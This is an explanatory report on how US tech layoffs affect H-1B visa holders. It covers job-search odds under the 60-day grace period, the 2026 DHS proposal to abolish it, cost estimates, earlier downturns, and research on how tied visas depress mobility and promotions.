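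### Employers that won't sponsor

The official median search length reflects offers from any employer, but visa holders can use only offers from employers that will sponsor them. If half of suitable employers sponsor, and offers come at random from all suitable employers, usable offers arrive half as often and the median search takes twice as long.

| Share of employers that sponsor | 60 days, 70-day median | 180 days, 70-day median | 60 days, 140-day median | 180 days, 140-day median |
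|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 81% | 20% | 56% |
| Half | 20% | 56% | 11% | 34% |
| A quarter | 11% | 34% | 6% | 19% |

With slow hiring and only a quarter of employers sponsoring, even a 180-day grace period would leave four in five workers without a sponsor.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for an engineer who applies only to companies known to sponsor visas, since he wastes less time on companies that don't. But the share of employers that sponsor can fall in a downturn. Certified H-1B applications fell sharply at Google and Amazon in the year to the second quarter of 2026. An engineer laid off by one of those companies would look first to the other, and so would many of his former colleagues.

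### What the model leaves out

In the model, the search starts the day after the job ends. Many workers start earlier, because they get paid notice or see the layoffs coming. Notice can matter as much as the grace period. An engineer with 60 days' paid notice has 120 days in all to search, which raises his chance of finding a job in time from 37% to 65%.

It also assumes that an offer could come on the first day, although employers take weeks to interview and decide. If nobody gets an offer in the first 21 days but the median search still lasts 70 days, the chance at 60 days falls to about 30% and the chance at 180 days rises to about 87%. A longer grace period then helps more.

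Differences between workers, by contrast, reduce the benefit of a longer grace period. If everyone found work at the same constant rate, a median search of ten weeks would imply an average of about 14. The average in the 2025 figures was more than 20 weeks, which suggests that some people find work much more slowly than others, or that the chance of an offer falls as a search goes on. The people still looking after 60 days would then be the ones extra time helps least.

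A deadline also changes how people search. Visa holders may apply more widely than citizens and accept worse offers, so they may find jobs faster than the official median suggests. With 180 days, they might spend some of that time waiting for a better job. The model would then overstate how many more people would find a job in time under a longer grace period, though some would end up in better jobs.

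Savings matter because the grace period gives no permission to work. A worker who can pay for only three months of rent gains little from a fourth, fifth or sixth month. Some people the model counts as failures would stay by another route, such as a spouse's status.

### How AI could slow rehiring

AI could leave laid-off workers with fewer openings to apply for. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) studies this with a simulated job market of 300 people and 25 firms, each firm starting with eight positions. In each period, firms open or close positions and people look for openings. Each person who finds one sends a single application.

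AI systems then enter the market as applicants. Each one applies to five firms per period and misses no openings. If a firm rejects one, another takes its place. A firm fills each opening with the cheapest applicant who is good enough, and it dismisses a person if replacing them with AI would save more in wages over 12 periods than the dismissal costs. Real software companies don't receive job applications from AI systems, but Fofanah argues that buying AI software to do a job is economically the same as hiring an AI worker, since either way the firm fills a position at a certain cost.

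When AI costs 70% of a human wage, unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points compared with otherwise identical runs without AI, and about 12 fewer people have jobs at the end. To isolate the effect of layoffs, Fofanah raised the cost of dismissal until firms stopped dismissing anyone. About five fewer people still had jobs than in the runs without AI, because AI had taken openings that they would have filled. Layoffs accounted for the other seven or so.

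Firms dismiss about 22 people in each run, and 94% of them find another job at some point. But the rise in unemployment is greatest when AI arrives, at 8 to 9 percentage points, and shrinks to about 3 by the middle of the run as firms expand and rehire. People dismissed in the first wave therefore look for work at the worst time. A citizen with savings can wait for the recovery, but a sponsored worker may have to leave the country before then.

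In the simulation, more expensive AI is worse for employment. When AI is cheap, firms expand to 312 positions on average, and people fill some of the new ones. When AI costs as much as a person, firms have only 277 positions and AI still fills many of the openings, so unemployment rises by 9.2 points even though firms dismiss nobody. In that market, an engineer with a secure job would be safe, but a foreign graduate looking for a first job would be at risk, as would an engineer whose employer closed for some other reason. US payroll records since 2022 show fewer departures and slower hiring, which looks more like this case than like a wave of layoffs.

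The rise in unemployment is less than one point if customers buy much more when prices fall, and 7.2 points if they buy only a little more. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for software.

The simulation cannot supply a job-finding rate for the grace period model, because Fofanah chose its inputs to show a mechanism, its wages cannot fall, and its periods do not correspond to days or weeks. It does give a reason to expect more layoffs and longer job searches at the same time, and the two effects multiply.

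In the earlier illustration, 22,000 H-1B workers in computing are laid off in a year. With a 70-day median search, about 14,000 of them would have no new sponsor after 60 days. That number would be about 21,000 if layoffs rose by half, or about 17,500 if searches took twice as long instead. With both changes, it would be about 26,300, nearly twice the original 14,000. Both increases are hypothetical.

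### The proposal to end the grace period

On 11 September 2026, DHS published its proposal to delete the regulation that created the grace period. This would end the grace period for every group of workers it covers and for their families. According to Boundless' *DHS Proposes Ending 60-Day Grace Period for H-1B and Other Foreign Workers* (2026), affected workers would generally fall out of status the day after their job ended, unless they had another basis for staying.

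If the grace period were ended, a new employer could still petition for a laid-off worker, but normally only while the worker was still in the old job. In the model, an engineer with 60 days' paid notice would have a 37% chance of getting a petition filed in time, down from 65% today. An engineer dismissed without notice would have no chance, down from 37%. Workers would therefore depend on how much notice their employers gave.

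#### The legal argument

DHS argues that the law ties a worker's permission to stay to a particular job, so the permission should end when the job does. It says the grace period "disconnects the alien's lawful status from the very basis of eligibility", as IANS's *US proposes end to H-1B job-loss grace* (2026) reported. The department also says it did not sufficiently consider the rule's negative effects when adopting it in 2016, and that ending the grace period would bring its regulations into line with the statute and restore the earlier policy.

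Shen (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, replied that the law lets DHS set the time and conditions of a temporary worker's stay. DHS used that power to create the grace period and is now using the same power to abolish it. He argued that nothing in that provision requires a worker to leave on the day the job ends. He added that an agency that changes a rule should explain why and consider both the people who relied on the old rule and less disruptive alternatives.

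Shen seems right that the law allows a grace period, because the power to set the time and conditions of a stay is broad. If DHS is free to choose whether to offer one, the case for ending it depends on the benefits and harms of doing so.

#### The workload argument

The department also says that the grace period creates work for U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). From October 2017 to 20 May 2026, the agency received more than 1.9 million petitions and applications, about 220,000 a year, in which an officer may have had to consider whether the grace period applied. Officers may have to establish when a job ended, often from payroll records alone, and then decide how many of the 60 days to allow.

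Shen calls the 1.9 million a "screening universe". It is the number of files an officer may have had to check, but DHS did not say how many needed more than a first look or how long the checks took. If the change saved ten minutes on every file, it would save about 37,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 20 full-time staff.

Removing the grace period would probably save an officer less than ten minutes on a case. The officer would no longer have to decide how many days to allow, but would still need to find out when the old job ended to tell whether the new employer had filed in time.

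Shen also expects extra work, because laid-off workers would rush to apply for visitor status, often with incomplete evidence, and new employers would then have to petition separately. More workers would need consulate appointments, and DHS itself expects a slight increase in cases sent to immigration court. Shen gives no figures for this work either. The rush to visitor status may be smaller than he predicts, because lawyers already report more refusals of these applications and workers would have to apply before their jobs ended.

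#### Why 3,795 is not the number of people laid off

In the proposal, DHS estimated that an average of 65,752 workers a year lost or changed jobs between fiscal 2021 and 2025, and that 3,795 of them had a petition from a new employer within the grace period. That is about 6%, but it isn't the success rate for people who lost their jobs, because the 65,752 also includes people who changed jobs.

The 65,752 figure comes from revoked petitions. When a worker resigns for a better job, the old employer normally withdraws its petition, just as it does after a layoff. Most of these workers were probably changing jobs by choice. USCIS approved about 68,000 moves to a new employer in fiscal 2025, far more than the 5,178 that DHS counted within the grace period that year.

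DHS's figure of 3,795 counts new petitions filed within 60 days after the old employer withdrew its petition, which may happen some time after the job ends. The count therefore misses laid-off workers whose new employers filed before the withdrawal, and it may include some whose new employers filed after the 60-day grace period had run out. It also leaves out everyone who switched to another status, left the country or looked for a sponsor without success, and it includes some people who resigned.

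The figure of 3,795 is a rough count of the workers who found a new sponsor after their old one let them go. They are the people most likely to lose from the proposal, since they used the grace period successfully. That many successes would imply about 10,400 people searching each year at the model's 37% success rate, or about 18,600 at a 20% rate. The department could replace these guesses with a measurement, because its records contain the dates of withdrawals and new petitions.

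#### What would it cost?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that ending the grace period would have a net cost of $121 million to $762 million a year, with a central estimate of $263 million (*Ending H-1B Grace Period Fails Cost-Benefit Test*, 2026).

| Millions of dollars a year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost pay of workers who leave and return | 113.1 | 214.9 | 567.1 |
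| Lost earnings of their spouses | 5.1 | 26.7 | 102.9 |
| Airfare | 6.0 | 15.0 | 43.6 |
| Deportation cases, recruiting and consular work | 0.5 | 7.0 | 48.6 |
| Savings for USCIS | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Net cost | 121.5 | 262.8 | 762.1 |

Lost pay makes up about 90% of the costs in the low scenario. CCIA assumed that each of the 5,178 workers DHS counted in fiscal 2025 would lose two months' pay at $131,000 a year, the median for H-1B workers in that group. The two-month figure comes from an illustration in DHS's proposal.

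The estimate assumes, as CCIA acknowledges, that all those workers would have to leave and come back. Some would avoid this by finding a new sponsor during their notice period or persuading their old employer to keep them on the payroll for a few more weeks. If half of the workers did so, the cost would fall by about half.

CCIA also counts a worker's lost pay as a loss to the country even if somebody else does the work. DHS presumes that employers will offer the jobs to equally qualified US workers or petition for the foreign worker again (Heavey 2026, *Trump administration proposes waiving grace period for H-1B holders after job loss*). If a US worker took the job at once, most of the pay would go to that worker and not be lost to the country. That would happen in some cases, but in every case the new employer had already chosen the foreign worker and paid to petition for them.

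The higher scenarios depend on weaker assumptions than the low one, which is the easiest to check. The central scenario uses DHS's multiplier to increase pay by 46% to account for benefits, which explains about half of the increase in lost pay from the low scenario. The rest must come from longer absences or more people. The high scenario also assumes that the number of affected workers keeps growing until fiscal 2027. CCIA's members include companies that sponsor H-1B workers.

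All three of CCIA's scenarios count workers who leave and return, but not the value of the work lost when someone never comes back. The low scenario allows only about $1,160 per household for airfare, which would not cover flights to Hyderabad for a family of four.

A simpler comparison by CCIA is more convincing. It calculated that USCIS would save $3 million a year if the change took ten minutes off the work on every relevant file, and that one extra month without pay for 273 workers would cost more than that. Those 273 are about one in 19 of the workers in the low scenario. On the evidence so far, the workload savings are very unlikely to cover the costs.

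This doesn't address the concerns of people who want the jobs to go to US workers, for whom a foreign engineer's lost pay is part of the goal. But the possible gain is small. Even if US workers permanently took all 5,178 jobs, that would equal about 3% of the job cuts that technology companies announced in the first eleven months of 2026.

#### Where the proposal stands

The comment period closed on 10 November 2026. By that night the government had posted 31,383 comments, up from about 27,000 on 2 November, according to IANS's *H-1B grace period plan draws 31,000 comments* (2026). The proposal to charge for OPT had drawn 8,947 comments. The count shows how much people care about the grace period, but not how many commenters oppose ending it.

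The 60-day grace period remains in force until a final rule takes effect, and DHS has to review the comments before it can issue one. Jeff Joseph, an immigration lawyer at Manifest Law, noted that the 2016 rule faced little opposition and took effect about twelve and a half months after it was proposed. At the same pace, the grace period would end in late September 2027, though lawsuits could delay that.

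The proposal doesn't settle what would happen to people already in their grace period when a final rule took effect, or when a job ends for someone on paid leave. That end date would matter far more if the worker had to leave the country the next day.

### Would a returning worker face the $100,000 fee?

A worker forced to leave would need a new employer to petition for him while he is abroad. Whether that employer would owe $100,000 depends on how the courts rule and on whether the worker still has a valid visa stamp.

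According to Forum Together's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* (2026), President Trump's proclamation of 19 September 2025 applied the fee to new visa applicants outside the United States, but not to people who already had valid H-1B visas. A laid-off engineer with a valid visa stamp could therefore probably return without triggering the fee. But many have no valid stamp, because they switched to H-1B status inside the country or let an old stamp expire.

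The government is not currently collecting the fee. A court ruled in June 2026 that the administration had exceeded its legal authority by imposing it, and that ruling stands while the First Circuit appeals court considers the case. The administration renewed the fee in September 2026, so collection could resume if the government wins.

DHS has proposed a separate fee of $103,265 for petitions under the annual cap. It would not normally affect H-1B workers laid off by software companies, because they have already been counted against the cap, but it would affect a programmer moving from a university job to a software company.

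| Worker | $100,000 fee from 2025, if a court revives it | Proposed $103,265 fee |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B engineer who finds a new sponsor without leaving | No | No |
| H-1B engineer abroad with a valid visa stamp | Probably not | No |
| H-1B engineer abroad without a valid stamp | Yes | No |
| University programmer moving to a software company, without leaving | No | Yes |
| Foreign graduate in the country getting H-1B status for the first time | No | Yes |

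The two fees rest on different legal powers, so the June ruling does not decide whether the proposed one is lawful. DHS says the new fee would help pay for the immigration system. The Institute for Progress calculated that 53% of the expected revenue, or $4.65 billion, would go to agencies outside DHS, including the immigration courts. That implies total revenue of about $8.8 billion a year, which is what 85,000 petitions would raise at the full fee. DHS therefore seems to expect employers to fill the whole cap despite the fee.

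The advocacy group FWD.us calls the charge a tax in *The H-1B Tax Would Price America Out of the Global Race*, because the money would pay for things unrelated to processing a petition. The group also says about $13,840 of the charge would cover staff whom employers already pay for through fees for faster decisions. The comment period closed on 24 September 2026, and the proposal is not yet final.

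If DHS ended the grace period and a court revived the 2025 fee of $100,000, many laid-off workers without a valid visa stamp would probably lose their US careers. The fee is about nine months' pay for an engineer earning $131,000, and few employers would pay it to bring back someone they could replace. CCIA's estimate doesn't include the fee, and its low figure of $121 million assumes that the workers come back after two months.

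## What happened to visa holders in earlier tech downturns?

In the three tech downturns since 2000, employers hired fewer foreign workers. Some of those already in the United States lost their jobs, went unpaid, found another sponsor or went home. Nobody knows how many did each, because the government has never published a count of H-1B workers who lose their jobs. Employers went back to hiring foreign programmers after each downturn, but they may not this time if AI permanently reduces demand for that work.

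### 2001 to 2003: the dot-com crash

Internet companies hired heavily in the late 1990s, and many collapsed when investors stopped funding them. The best account of how this affected visa holders is *H-1B Foreign Workers* (2003), by GAO (now called the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Between 2001 and 2002, the number of US citizens working as systems analysts and programmers fell by about 147,000, or 8.5%.

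H-1B hiring under the annual cap fell by more than half, from 163,600 in fiscal 2001 to 79,100 in fiscal 2002, when the cap was 195,000. The lower number would still have filled the normal cap of 65,000, so a full cap today is poor evidence that the software industry is healthy.

| H-1B approvals | Fiscal 2001 | Fiscal 2002 | Fiscal 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New employment, worker abroad | 115,759 | 36,494 | 41,895 |
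| New employment, worker already in the US | 85,320 | 67,090 | 63,419 |
| Continuing employment | 130,127 | 93,953 | 112,026 |
| Total | 331,206 | 197,537 | 217,340 |
| Computer-related jobs | 191,397 | 75,114 | about 83,100 |
| Workers born in India | 161,561 | 64,980 | 79,166 |

H-1B approvals fell most steeply for workers still abroad, dropping by 68% in one year, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Characteristics of Specialty Occupation Workers (H-1B)* reports (2003 and 2004).

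People already in H-1B jobs suffered too. Approvals for continuing employment in computer-related jobs fell from about 80,700 to 49,500. That drop of about 31,000 is the closest official figure to a count of established workers in trouble, but it probably overstates their number. Some workers had become permanent residents, and others weren't due for renewal. Employers had also rushed to file in late 2000, before a fee doubled to $1,000, and submitted 128,758 petitions of all kinds that quarter, compared with 53,888 a year later.

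Transfers within multinationals, which use L-1 visas, hardly fell. The State Department issued 59,384 L-1 visas in fiscal 2001 and 57,721 in fiscal 2002. L-1 status can't be transferred to a new employer, so L-1 workers who lost their jobs had fewer options than H-1B workers.

GAO also asked employers how they chose whom to lay off. Of the 145 it approached, 36 agreed to talk. Thirty of those had made layoffs, and 19 said they had laid off H-1B workers. All 30 said that visa status played no part in their choices. A few added that H-1B workers were often the last to go because many of them developed new products. Employers with something to hide were presumably less likely to agree to talk.

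#### Four answers in nine months

Laid-off workers had no grace period, and the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), the predecessor of USCIS, could not settle on what to tell them. Portability was new, and the law didn't make clear whether it covered someone who had already lost a job. In 2001 the agency gave four different answers:

- **March:** INS spokesperson Eyleen Schmidt told Chaabra (2001), in *INS Spokesperson, On Being Laid Off*, that workers were out of status as soon as the job ended. The agency could still approve a new employer's petition if "extraordinary circumstances" surrounded the layoff, such as a complete lack of warning. A widely believed 10-day allowance for finding a new job was a myth.
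- **May:** The agency's business liaison office took a harder line, according to Mondaq's *Business Transitions and H-1Bs*. Laid-off workers lost their status immediately and couldn't use portability at all.
- **June:** Two senior officials, Pearson and Cronin (2001), in *Initial Guidance for Processing H-1B Petitions*, told staff that the agency planned to allow a reasonable period "such as 60 days". Officers were not to apply that standard until a final rule existed, and had to consult headquarters before refusing anyone on these grounds.
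- **November:** The agency's Nebraska office told immigration lawyers that 30 days without a job was "a significant break in status", which officers could excuse but didn't have to, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported.

The confusion continued into 2003, when some employers told GAO that workers unemployed for more than three months had to leave the country and re-enter before starting a new job. Officials had been drafting a rule since October 2000 but disagreed about it. Immigration staff worried about enforcement, and Labor Department officials worried that unemployed H-1B workers would claim unemployment insurance. The Department of Homeland Security told GAO that the rule was a priority, but the 60-day grace period did not take effect until January 2017, more than 15 years after Pearson and Cronin had suggested it.

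Laid-off workers probably had more time in practice than the rules implied. Schmidt said that an officer who came across a laid-off worker would not treat them as deportable until the agency had revoked the old petition. GAO found that officials took six months to a year to record revocations, partly because nobody was worried about reaching the cap. A programmer could therefore look for work for months, but the INS might refuse the next petition.

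#### Waiting without pay

Many Indian programmers worked for "body shops", small contractors that recruited them and hired them out to other companies. *Global Body Shopping*, Xiang Biao's book about this trade, dates "benching" workers between contracts to around 2000, after companies had finished fixing the Y2K bug in old software. US law required employers to keep paying benched H-1B workers, but some did not.

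The Labor Department found that employers owed $1.6 million to 339 H-1B workers in fiscal 2000 and $4.2 million to 580 in fiscal 2002. GAO cautioned that the increase might simply reflect growth in the number of H-1B workers. Most of the employers had brought workers into the country and paid them nothing until there was work for them. These small totals may leave out some violations, because investigators could generally act only on a complaint or a credible tip, and workers were reluctant to complain about the employer their visas depended on.

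In one case, the New Jersey contractor Ken Technologies petitioned for a programmer, Prasad, at $45,700 a year. Prasad arrived on 18 February 2001 and went back to India on 17 July. According to a Department of Labor brief, the company had given Prasad no work and had not properly ended the job. Five months' pay would have been about $19,000.

Visa holders had no grace period after losing a job, so an unpaid worker who had not been formally dismissed had a reason to stay quiet, since his employer might still place him with a client. Researchers found that contract programmers often had to go home when contracts ran out, and that some were reluctant to bring their families to the United States, according to Newswise's *Contingent Workers Face Obstacles With Optimism*.

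#### How many went home?

Every estimate of returns to India comes from people in the industry. The publisher of a website for Indian technology workers told domain-b (2002) that about 1,000 of these workers had come back from the United States in March 2001 alone, and thousands more later that year. But an executive at Sun Microsystems in Bangalore told eWeek's *Homeward Bound* in 2001 that far fewer were returning than were still leaving India.

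TiE, a network of entrepreneurs with Indian roots, estimated in 2003 that 15,000 to 20,000 people had returned to India, according to Rediff's *60,000 IT professionals in US return home* (2007). If all of them had been on H-1Bs, they would have made up 6% to 8% of the about 250,000 Indians who held that status in 2001. Some were citizens or green card holders, so the real share was probably lower.

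By 2007 TiE's estimate had risen to about 60,000. If these figures are roughly right, most of the returns happened after US hiring had recovered, and better jobs in India probably explain more of them than US layoffs do. The New York Times reported an estimate by NASSCOM, India's software industry association, that 30,000 professionals had moved back in 18 months during the mid-2000s boom. An Indian minister told parliament that NASSCOM had not specifically studied returnees, though it estimated that about 20,000 had joined IT firms in India.

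Better figures are hard to get because governments record arrivals much more carefully than departures (Breschi, Lissoni and Miguelez, 2018). GAO found that US departure records were missing for about a fifth of foreign visitors. *Return Migrants' Self-selection*, the 2018 paper, instead matched US patents to LinkedIn profiles to follow 5,532 Indian inventors who had moved to the United States. Among those who came for work, the more inventive were more likely to return, so going home was not necessarily a sign of failure.

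Programmers who returned to India in 2002 also joined an industry that was about to grow rapidly. Khanna and Morales (2024), in *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream*, argue that the H-1B programme contributed to that growth. Indian students chose computing partly in the hope of moving to the United States. Many never got a visa, and others came home when theirs expired, which gave Indian firms a large skilled workforce. India overtook the United States as the leading software exporter in the mid-2000s. In their model, Indian IT output in 2010 was 25% higher than it would have been if half as many Indians had migrated on H-1B visas since 1995.

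US demand was recovering by then too. Employers filed 50,633 H-1B petitions in the first quarter of fiscal 2003 and 66,373 in the last, the highest quarterly total in two years. Approvals for computer-related jobs rose by 11% over the year and approvals for Indians by 22%, but both were still less than half their fiscal 2001 levels.

### 2008 and 2009: the financial crisis

Much less is known about visa holders in the recession that followed the 2008 banking crisis. Overall US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, but GAO did not repeat its interviews about layoffs. According to GAO's *H-1B Visa Program* (2011), demand for new H-1B workers exceeded the cap in most years from 2000 to 2009.

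In the first week of filing in April 2008, employers submitted about 163,000 H-1B petitions for 85,000 places. Demand then weakened, and the following year they took until December to fill the cap. Laid-off workers still had no grace period, and U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services still decided case by case whether to overlook a gap between jobs.

Congress also made it harder for some banks to hire foreign workers. The Employ American Workers Act, part of the February 2009 stimulus law, covered companies that had received government rescue money. For two years, they could hire new H-1B workers only under rules that normally applied to employers with an unusually large share of H-1B staff. They had to try to recruit US workers first, and to promise that they had not displaced a US worker from a similar job in the 90 days before filing the petition and would not in the 90 days after.

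The law did not apply to a bank's existing H-1B staff, but it did apply when a bank hired an H-1B worker from another employer. A programmer laid off by one rescued bank would naturally have applied to others, many of which had also just laid off staff. The law therefore probably closed off some of the jobs that laid-off visa holders most needed, though there seems to be no count of how many it affected. Its supporters could reasonably reply that taxpayers had not rescued the banks so they could replace American staff.

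*America's Loss Is the World's Gain* surveyed 1,203 Indian and Chinese returnees around this time to find out why they had left. Because it covered only people who had already gone home, it can't show what share of laid-off visa holders did so.

### 2022 and 2023: the post-pandemic layoffs

Technology companies laid off more than 45,000 workers in November 2022, according to SHRM. Experts it consulted estimated that 10% to 30% of those in the announced layoffs held H-1B visas, which would be 4,500 to 13,500 people that month, but they gave no basis for the range. Even at Meta, a heavy user of the programme, the share was only about 15%, so 30% looks too high for the whole industry. The layoffs also included recruiters, sales staff and people outside the United States.

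This was the first big wave of tech layoffs since the grace period began. Fortune reported in 2023 that 90% of laid-off H-1B workers found new work. That is the most encouraging figure, and it is far above the 37% that the model in the previous section gives for a 60-day search. For 90% to find work within 60 days, with two weeks for paperwork, half would have needed an offer within about 14 days. If they also had 60 days' paid notice, half would have needed one within about a month, which is more believable.

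The difference may also arise because the 90% could include workers who found new jobs but missed the deadline for finding a sponsor, such as those who took a job from abroad or after some months on a spouse's status. But the figure suggests that the model is too pessimistic for a downturn limited mostly to large technology companies. Sophie Alcorn, an immigration lawyer in Silicon Valley, told SHRM that start-ups with money to spend were contacting her about hiring people the big companies had laid off.

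#### Requests for a longer grace period

Immigration lawyers and Indian American groups wanted visa holders to have more time after a layoff. In *Layoffs Will Hurt Nonimmigrant Workers the Most* (November 2022), Mehta and Box argued that Indians would suffer most and that the Biden administration had the power to help. A presidential advisory commission later recommended extending the grace period to 180 days.

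The administration kept the grace period at 60 days. In March 2023 Ur Jaddou, the director of USCIS, wrote to the Foundation for India and Indian Diaspora Studies, which had taken up the workers' cause. She said some workers wrongly assumed they had "no option but to leave the country within 60 days", according to Rediff's *Fired H1B staffers need to leave US in 60 days* (2023). She was right that they had other options, but these depended on officers' discretion, so they were a weak reason not to extend the grace period.

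#### Paused green cards

The layoffs also delayed green cards for visa holders who kept their jobs. Google, for example, paused its green card applications. Avram Morell, an immigration lawyer, warned in SHRM that the Labor Department would audit applications already under way when a company announced layoffs.

These pauses also affected people who had found new jobs. A laid-off engineer whose new employer had made layoffs could get H-1B status straight away but might wait months for that employer to start her green card application.

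### How the present compares

| | 2001–03 | 2008–09 | 2022–23 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause of job losses | Collapse of internet companies | Financial crisis | Over-hiring and higher interest rates | Disputed, with AI probably a partial cause |
| Time to find a new sponsor | None guaranteed | None guaranteed | Up to 60 days | Up to 60 days, which the government proposes to end |
| Annual cap | 195,000 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
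| Demand for new H-1B workers | Use of the cap halved | Cap took months to fill | Lottery every year | Lottery entries down 38.5%, mainly because of a new fee |

Visa holders today have clearer rights than those in 2001 and 2009 did, though they would lose that advantage if the government ended the 60-day grace period. Workers laid off in 2022 had the same grace period and a better chance of extending their stay as visitors than workers have now.

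Returns to India may also be higher now. NDTV's *Panic In Silicon Valley* reports an estimate by Xpheno, an Indian staffing firm, that more than 15,000 technology professionals came back from the United States in 2025. That is about as many as TiE estimated in 2003 for the whole period after the dot-com crash. Das's *More Indian techies returning from US due to bleak job mkt* reports another 7,300 returns in 2026 up to the time it was written. Far more Indians work in American technology now than in 2001, so the share leaving may be no higher. Weak hiring and visa policy are both driving people home, and Xpheno's totals don't show how many left for each reason.

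### If the old jobs do not come back

In a temporary downturn, laid-off visa holders mainly need time. They can take a worse job with any sponsor, or go home and return when hiring picks up. The law that created portability made returning easier by letting people who had held H-1B status in the previous six years, and had not used up the six-year limit, come back without another place under the cap. That rule still applies, but a returning worker without a valid visa stamp could face the $100,000 fee if the courts revive it.

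If AI lowers demand permanently, extra time is worth less, because the jobs he is waiting for may never reappear. People in the green card queue would also face the risk of a layoff every year until they reached the front. Suppose an engineer has twelve years to wait and the same chance of losing her job as everyone else in the industry:

| Layoff rate over the twelve years | Chance of at least one layoff |
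|---|---|
| 2% every year | 22% |
| 10% for two years, then 2% | 34% |
| 5% every year | 46% |
| 10% every year | 72% |

The rates are illustrative and assume that each year's risk is independent. At these rates, a moderate but lasting rise in layoffs could do more harm than a severe slump that ends after two years. A worker would also have to look for each new sponsor in a weaker market.

India might also be less of a refuge than it was in 2002, when programmers returned to an industry that was taking on work from the United States. If AI now does the routine coding and testing that American companies used to send to India, jobs could shrink in both countries at once. Returnees already earn less and get no preference from employers unless they have data or AI skills, according to Tabla's *Trump's H-1B crackdown starting to drive tech talent back to India*. But the 125 largest Indian offices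 of multinational companies still hired about 2,800 experienced returnees from the United States in a year.

Some software work moved to India after 2001 and never came back. American software employment grew anyway, as companies found new uses for programmers. AI could also lead to more jobs by making software cheaper. Jobs for experienced developers have grown since 2022, which fits that view better than a permanent decline.

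Recovery in 2003 showed up first in the number of H-1B petitions. Petitions for workers abroad are a poor guide now, because the $100,000 fee would depress them even in a boom. Approvals for H-1B workers changing employers would be a better guide, because they usually rise when companies compete for staff, and neither the fee nor the cap normally affects them. If these approvals rose for ordinary software jobs, and companies also began hiring more beginners again, the slump would look like the earlier ones.

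Total H-1B approvals could recover without helping the workers who lost their jobs. Companies could hire thousands of AI specialists from abroad while the testers and maintenance programmers they had laid off found no sponsor and had to leave the country.

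## What does a tied visa do to pay, bargaining power and family life?

A tied visa probably lowers a skilled worker's pay by a few per cent, mainly because she passes up better jobs and waits longer for promotion. The loss seems to be largest while an employer is sponsoring her for a green card. There is less evidence on families, and it comes mostly from interviews, which can show how dependence on a sponsor affects people but not how many it harms.

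### Why the sponsor gains power

An employer can pay people less than they would earn elsewhere only if it is hard for them to leave. Economists call this ability monopsony power. Suppose a visa-dependent engineer considers the delay, paperwork and risk to her immigration status from changing jobs as bad as losing $5,000. She would turn down an outside offer that paid $4,000 more, so her employer doesn't have to match it. A citizen in the same job, who can change employers easily, would accept the offer or use it to get a raise.

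Fear of layoffs strengthens the employer's position. Suppose losing the job would cost the engineer $150,000, because she would probably have to leave the country, and would cost the citizen $30,000. If working unpaid weekends cut the chance of a layoff this year from 10% to 6%, those weekends would be worth up to $6,000 to her and $1,200 to him. These amounts are invented, but they show why she would agree to things he would refuse.

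US law limits this power, because a sponsor has to pay at least the going rate for the job and portability lets the worker leave. Gupta (2022), in *Labor Mobility, Firm Monopsony, and Entrepreneurship*, argues that employers therefore gain mainly by promoting people more slowly. Job titles account for more than 90% of the variation in wages, so an employer can pay the going rate for a software engineer and still save money by waiting three extra years to promote them to senior engineer.

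### Do visa holders change jobs less often?

In *How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?*, Hunt and Xie (2019) used a US survey of college graduates and found that temporary visa holders changed jobs voluntarily about as often as similar natives. But their rate of job changes jumped when they got permanent residence, which suggests that many had been waiting to move. From the size of the jump, Hunt and Xie estimated that the green card process cuts job changes by about 20%.

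The largest set of payroll records comes from six Indian IT services firms in the United States. Depew, Norlander and Sørensen (2014), in *Inter-Firm Mobility and Return Migration Patterns of Skilled Guest Workers*, followed about 70,000 of their employees, nearly all on H-1B or L-1 visas, who started between 2003 and 2011. Of the 7,779 who had joined early enough to use a full six years, 36% left for another US employer, 50% went back to India and about 14% stayed with the firm.

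The firms recorded only whether a departing worker had returned to India. Depew and colleagues counted everyone else who left as having quit, because a worker without a new sponsor would have been out of status. Some of them may have been laid off and found another job quickly.

Workers most often left for other US employers in the first two years. Departures fell in the third year and rose again in the fourth, apparently because workers waited for their employer to renew their three-year approvals before leaving. Low pay also led workers to leave, and a worker earning 10% less than a colleague was about 9% more likely to quit.

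Much of this freedom disappeared in the recession that began in late 2007. In good years, badly paid programmers could usually move to a better employer, but during the recession fewer people quit and more returned to India, especially the lower paid. The link between low pay and quitting weakened as state unemployment rose, and vanished when unemployment reached about 12%. Depew and colleagues see the returns as useful for US workers, since the number of foreign programmers falls when jobs are scarce. This also means that visa holders bear more of the harm from a downturn.

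#### The green card makes the difference

Differences in green card sponsorship help reconcile Hunt and Xie's jump with the high turnover at the Indian firms. In 2008 the ten largest offshore outsourcing firms sponsored only 6% as many people for green cards as for H-1B visas, compared with 64% at companies such as Microsoft, Google and Intel, according to figures that Depew and colleagues cite. Most programmers at the Indian firms were therefore not in the green card queue, and had much less to lose by leaving than a Google engineer halfway through the process.

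Gupta tested this using a change in green card waiting times. Until October 2005, sponsored workers could file the final green card application without waiting. Then queues appeared with little warning, reaching five to seven years for people from India and China and about one year for others. Gupta compared the LinkedIn histories of 130,090 immigrants from 2001 to 2010. Indian and Chinese employees became 8% less likely to change employers, relative to other immigrants, and their promotions fell by 13%. They were also 15% to 20% less likely to join a start-up, which might fail or be unable to complete a green card petition.

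Wright's newer paper, *The Missing Margin* (2026), reports much larger effects. Using LinkedIn histories matched to visa records, Wright compared the same people before and after their employer began the green card process. For every 100 Indian workers, moves to another employer fell from about 34 to 24 a year, and promotions and other internal moves fell from about 7 to 3. US workers in similar jobs showed almost no change.

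Wright's drop in promotions is probably too large, for three reasons:

- An employer normally starts the green card process after hiring someone, so the "before" period includes the move that brought many workers to their sponsor.
- The Labor Department certifies a particular job. An employer may delay a promotion because changing the duties could mean starting again, even if it has no wish to exploit the worker. The worker loses the promotion either way.
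- The estimate rests on the 8% to 9% of H-1B workers whom Wright could observe both before and after.

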